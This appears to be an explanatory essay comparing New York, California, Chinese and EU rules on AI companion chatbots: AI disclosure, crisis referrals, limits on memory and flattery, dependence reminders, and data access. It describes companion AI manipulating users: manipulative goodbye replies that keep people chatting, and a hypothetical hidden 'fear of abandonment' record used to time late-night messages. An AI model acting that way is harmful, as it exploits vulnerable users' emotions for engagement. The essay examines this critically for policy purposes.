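The US Federal Trade Commission has so far demanded information from chatbot companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm and use what people tell their chatbots. The commission can do this without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry itself doesn't require any company to change its product. States have been more aggressive, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

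### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

New York's 2025 law requires companies to notify users that they are dealing with an AI. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though it need not appear there more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* gives the wording, which applies to adults as well as children. China also requires companies to tell all users that they are dealing with an AI.

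California's SB 243 is narrower. Companies must tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Someone who downloads an app that advertises AI partners already knows this, so she may never see a notice. Companies must always tell users they know are minors that the chatbot is AI.

In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a broader bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that answers might be inaccurate, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. She objected that it would cover artistic content that isn't meant to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections. Companions are an awkward case for such a rule because a user may want a character to invent its own childhood, but not an evening the two of them supposedly spent talking.

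### Protecting minors and people in crisis

New York and California both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York requires companies to detect such messages (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). California also requires companies to publish details of their procedure and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they made. These reports will not show whether anyone contacted the crisis service or was helped by it.

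SB 1119 goes further for minors, requiring time limits, safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the bill.

China requires companies to collect the user's age and an emergency contact or guardian. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide, the company must intervene and contact that person. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.

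New York's 2026 law bans twelve categories of chatbot features for minors and users whose age has not been checked. With these users, a chatbot may not claim human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, flatter them, or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. One clause restricts memory by banning the use of information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the chatbot got more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session.

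For a 16-year-old, this rules out much of what defines a companion chatbot. If she mentions her mother's operation in one conversation, the chatbot can't ask how it went in a later one. The clause has no exception for safety. If she talks about self-harm one evening, it's unclear whether the chatbot may take that into account the next day. The new law leaves the older crisis duty in place, so a court might read the two together and allow it.

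### Limiting dependence

China's rules require companion products to remind users of the time they've spent after every two hours of continuous use. This applies to everyone in City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, although Latham & Watkins' summary ties the reminder to signs of dependence. Products must also prominently notify users who show signs of dependence that the content comes from an AI. California requires a break reminder every three hours, but only for known minors. New York requires a notice every three hours for all users, but it only has to state that they aren't talking to a human.

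Other rules restrict what the companion does. Chinese companies may not pander to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships. They also may not make dependence or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. The second rule looks easier to enforce because a regulator could rely on a company's design documents without having to prove harm to a particular user's relationships.

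New York's list is more concrete, but terms such as "flattery" are still open to interpretation. For example, "Well done for finishing your essay" might be encouragement from a tutor but flattery from a companion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends.

China also requires companies to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit by voice, keyword or button, and bars them from keeping the user there by continuing the interaction. This rule seems to cover the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which was for the chatbot to say it had one more thing to tell the user.

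The penalties differ too. China can fine companies up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, or up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health, and regulators can order a company to stop the service. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation under the 2026 law and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. Under SB 243, injured people can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

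### Seeing and deleting stored data

Neither SB 243 nor New York's companion laws give users a right to see or delete what a companion has stored. China's rules require companies to let users copy and delete their interaction data, including chat histories. Companies also need consent to pass this data to others, or to train models on the sensitive parts of it, unless another law provides otherwise.

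The GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data, to have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, to have the data erased. A company normally has a month to respond to a request. These rights also cover personal data that a product doesn't display as memories, though in practice deletion can fail even when the memory page looks empty.

Italy's data protection authority has used the GDPR against Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million after finding that Luka lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data, gave users inadequate information about it, and had no effective way to keep children out. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model. The case shows that a regulator can act against a companion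 product without a law specific to companions, but the decision didn't depend on whether users could see what Replika had inferred about them.

### A hidden record that a user fears abandonment

Suppose a user tells her companion about a father who left and a boyfriend who stopped answering her messages. The software infers that she fears abandonment and stores this where she can't see it. When she hasn't opened the app for a day, the software uses the record to time a message, "Are you still there?", for late in the evening, when she is likely to feel most alone.

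| Rule | Would it reveal the record? | Could she delete the record? | Would it forbid this use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | No | No | No |
| New York's 2025 law | No | No | No |
| New York's 2026 law | No | No | Probably, if she is a minor or hasn't passed an age check |
| China's rules | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, if the aim is to make her dependent |
| GDPR | Yes, if she asks | Usually | Not automatically |

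New York's 2026 law comes closest to banning the practice outright. The software is using a personal matter from an earlier session, which the law's memory clause forbids. The company could argue that it never "acquired" the fear from her, because its software inferred it. That argument would be weak, since the inference rests on what she said about her father and boyfriend, but no court has ruled on it yet.

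The clause matters most when the message is harmless. "Are you still there?" might break the separate ban on emotional appeals, but "Good evening" probably wouldn't, even if the software chose the time for the same reason. Neither ban protects an adult who has passed an age check. The law also gives her no right to see the record, so she would have trouble knowing she had anything to complain about.

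In China, the company would have a legal problem if it had designed the timer to make users dependent. A separate ban on psychological manipulation is harder to apply, because it covers only manipulation that leads the user into an unreasonable decision that harms her interests. Users have a right to copy and delete "interaction data", but the rules don't make clear whether this includes conclusions the software drew from a chat. Regulators may be more able than the user to find the timer, because companies must file their algorithms and submit a safety assessment before they launch a service.

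Under the GDPR, a companion product's record about an identifiable user is personal data, even if it is wrong. She can ask for a copy of everything the company holds about her without knowing that the record exists. If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it and ask for deletion. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can object. A record that she fears abandonment might also count as health data, in which case the company would usually need her explicit consent to make it. These rights can stop the practice once she acts, but she has to do most of the work.

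The EU's AI Act also bans deliberately manipulative techniques, but only if they distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. One late message would be unlikely to meet that test, but years of them might. Even then, the harm would be difficult to show.

California's general privacy law would give a user more access to a companion's hidden memory than SB 243 would. The privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see them. But the right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, so the company could have to show users its inferences about them and still refuse to delete those inferences.

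### Whether reminders work

There is little direct evidence on reminders that a companion is an AI, and what is known about attachment gives little reason to expect much from them. Knowing they were talking to an AI didn't prevent attachment among the women Feng and colleagues interviewed or the participants in the British trial, and they had no false belief for a reminder to correct.

The timing of the reminders is another weakness. The daily conversations in the British trial were far too short to trigger a two- or three-hour reminder. Someone who talks to a companion for 25 minutes six times a day spends two and a half hours with it but might never see a reminder, because no single conversation lasts long enough. Reminders based on total daily use would reach this person, but they would also interrupt people who write long stories with an AI and have no trouble stopping.

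Reminders could even do harm. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that telling an isolated person that her only confidant isn't human may make her feel more alone. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it deserves testing before more states copy the rule. Researchers could randomly assign existing companion users to different notices and measure their distress and the time they spend with the companion.

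The evidence is better for rules about how companions reply to a goodbye, because De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. A ban on such replies would probably let people leave sooner, but whether it would make them less dependent over a year is unknown.

### Cutting off people who have little else

A serious objection to these laws is that they may take support away from people with few other sources of it, such as the Elon respondent whose poor health kept them isolated. A teenager who can't talk to her parents may also rely on a chatbot, and a rule that alerts them when she mentions self-harm could lead her to stop mentioning it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a related objection to the California social media law the governor signed on the same day as SB 1119. It warned that the social media law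 would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences", Lecher reports.

The research so far only partly supports this objection. Warmer AI didn't improve people's health in the British trial, and in the survey of Character.AI users, companions didn't appear to make up for a lack of friends. The average user might therefore lose little if a companion became less affectionate. But neither study shows how people with nobody else to talk to would fare without a companion.

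China's regulators seem to accept that some people benefit from AI companions, since the rules encourage companion services for older people and others who need support. Yet several large companies responded to the same rules by closing companion features, which hurt adults who relied on them. A law can distinguish between losing an established companion and never having been offered one. New York could, for example, let a 17-year-old's existing chatbot remember what she has already told it while she looks for other help.

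The objection is much weaker against a right to see and delete stored records, or a ban on obstructing users who want to leave, because neither takes a companion away. It is strongest against sudden closures. China's rules require a company to tell users before it ends a service, or to promptly publish a notice if it can't, but they set no minimum notice period. Users have a right to copy their chats, but not to take the character with them.
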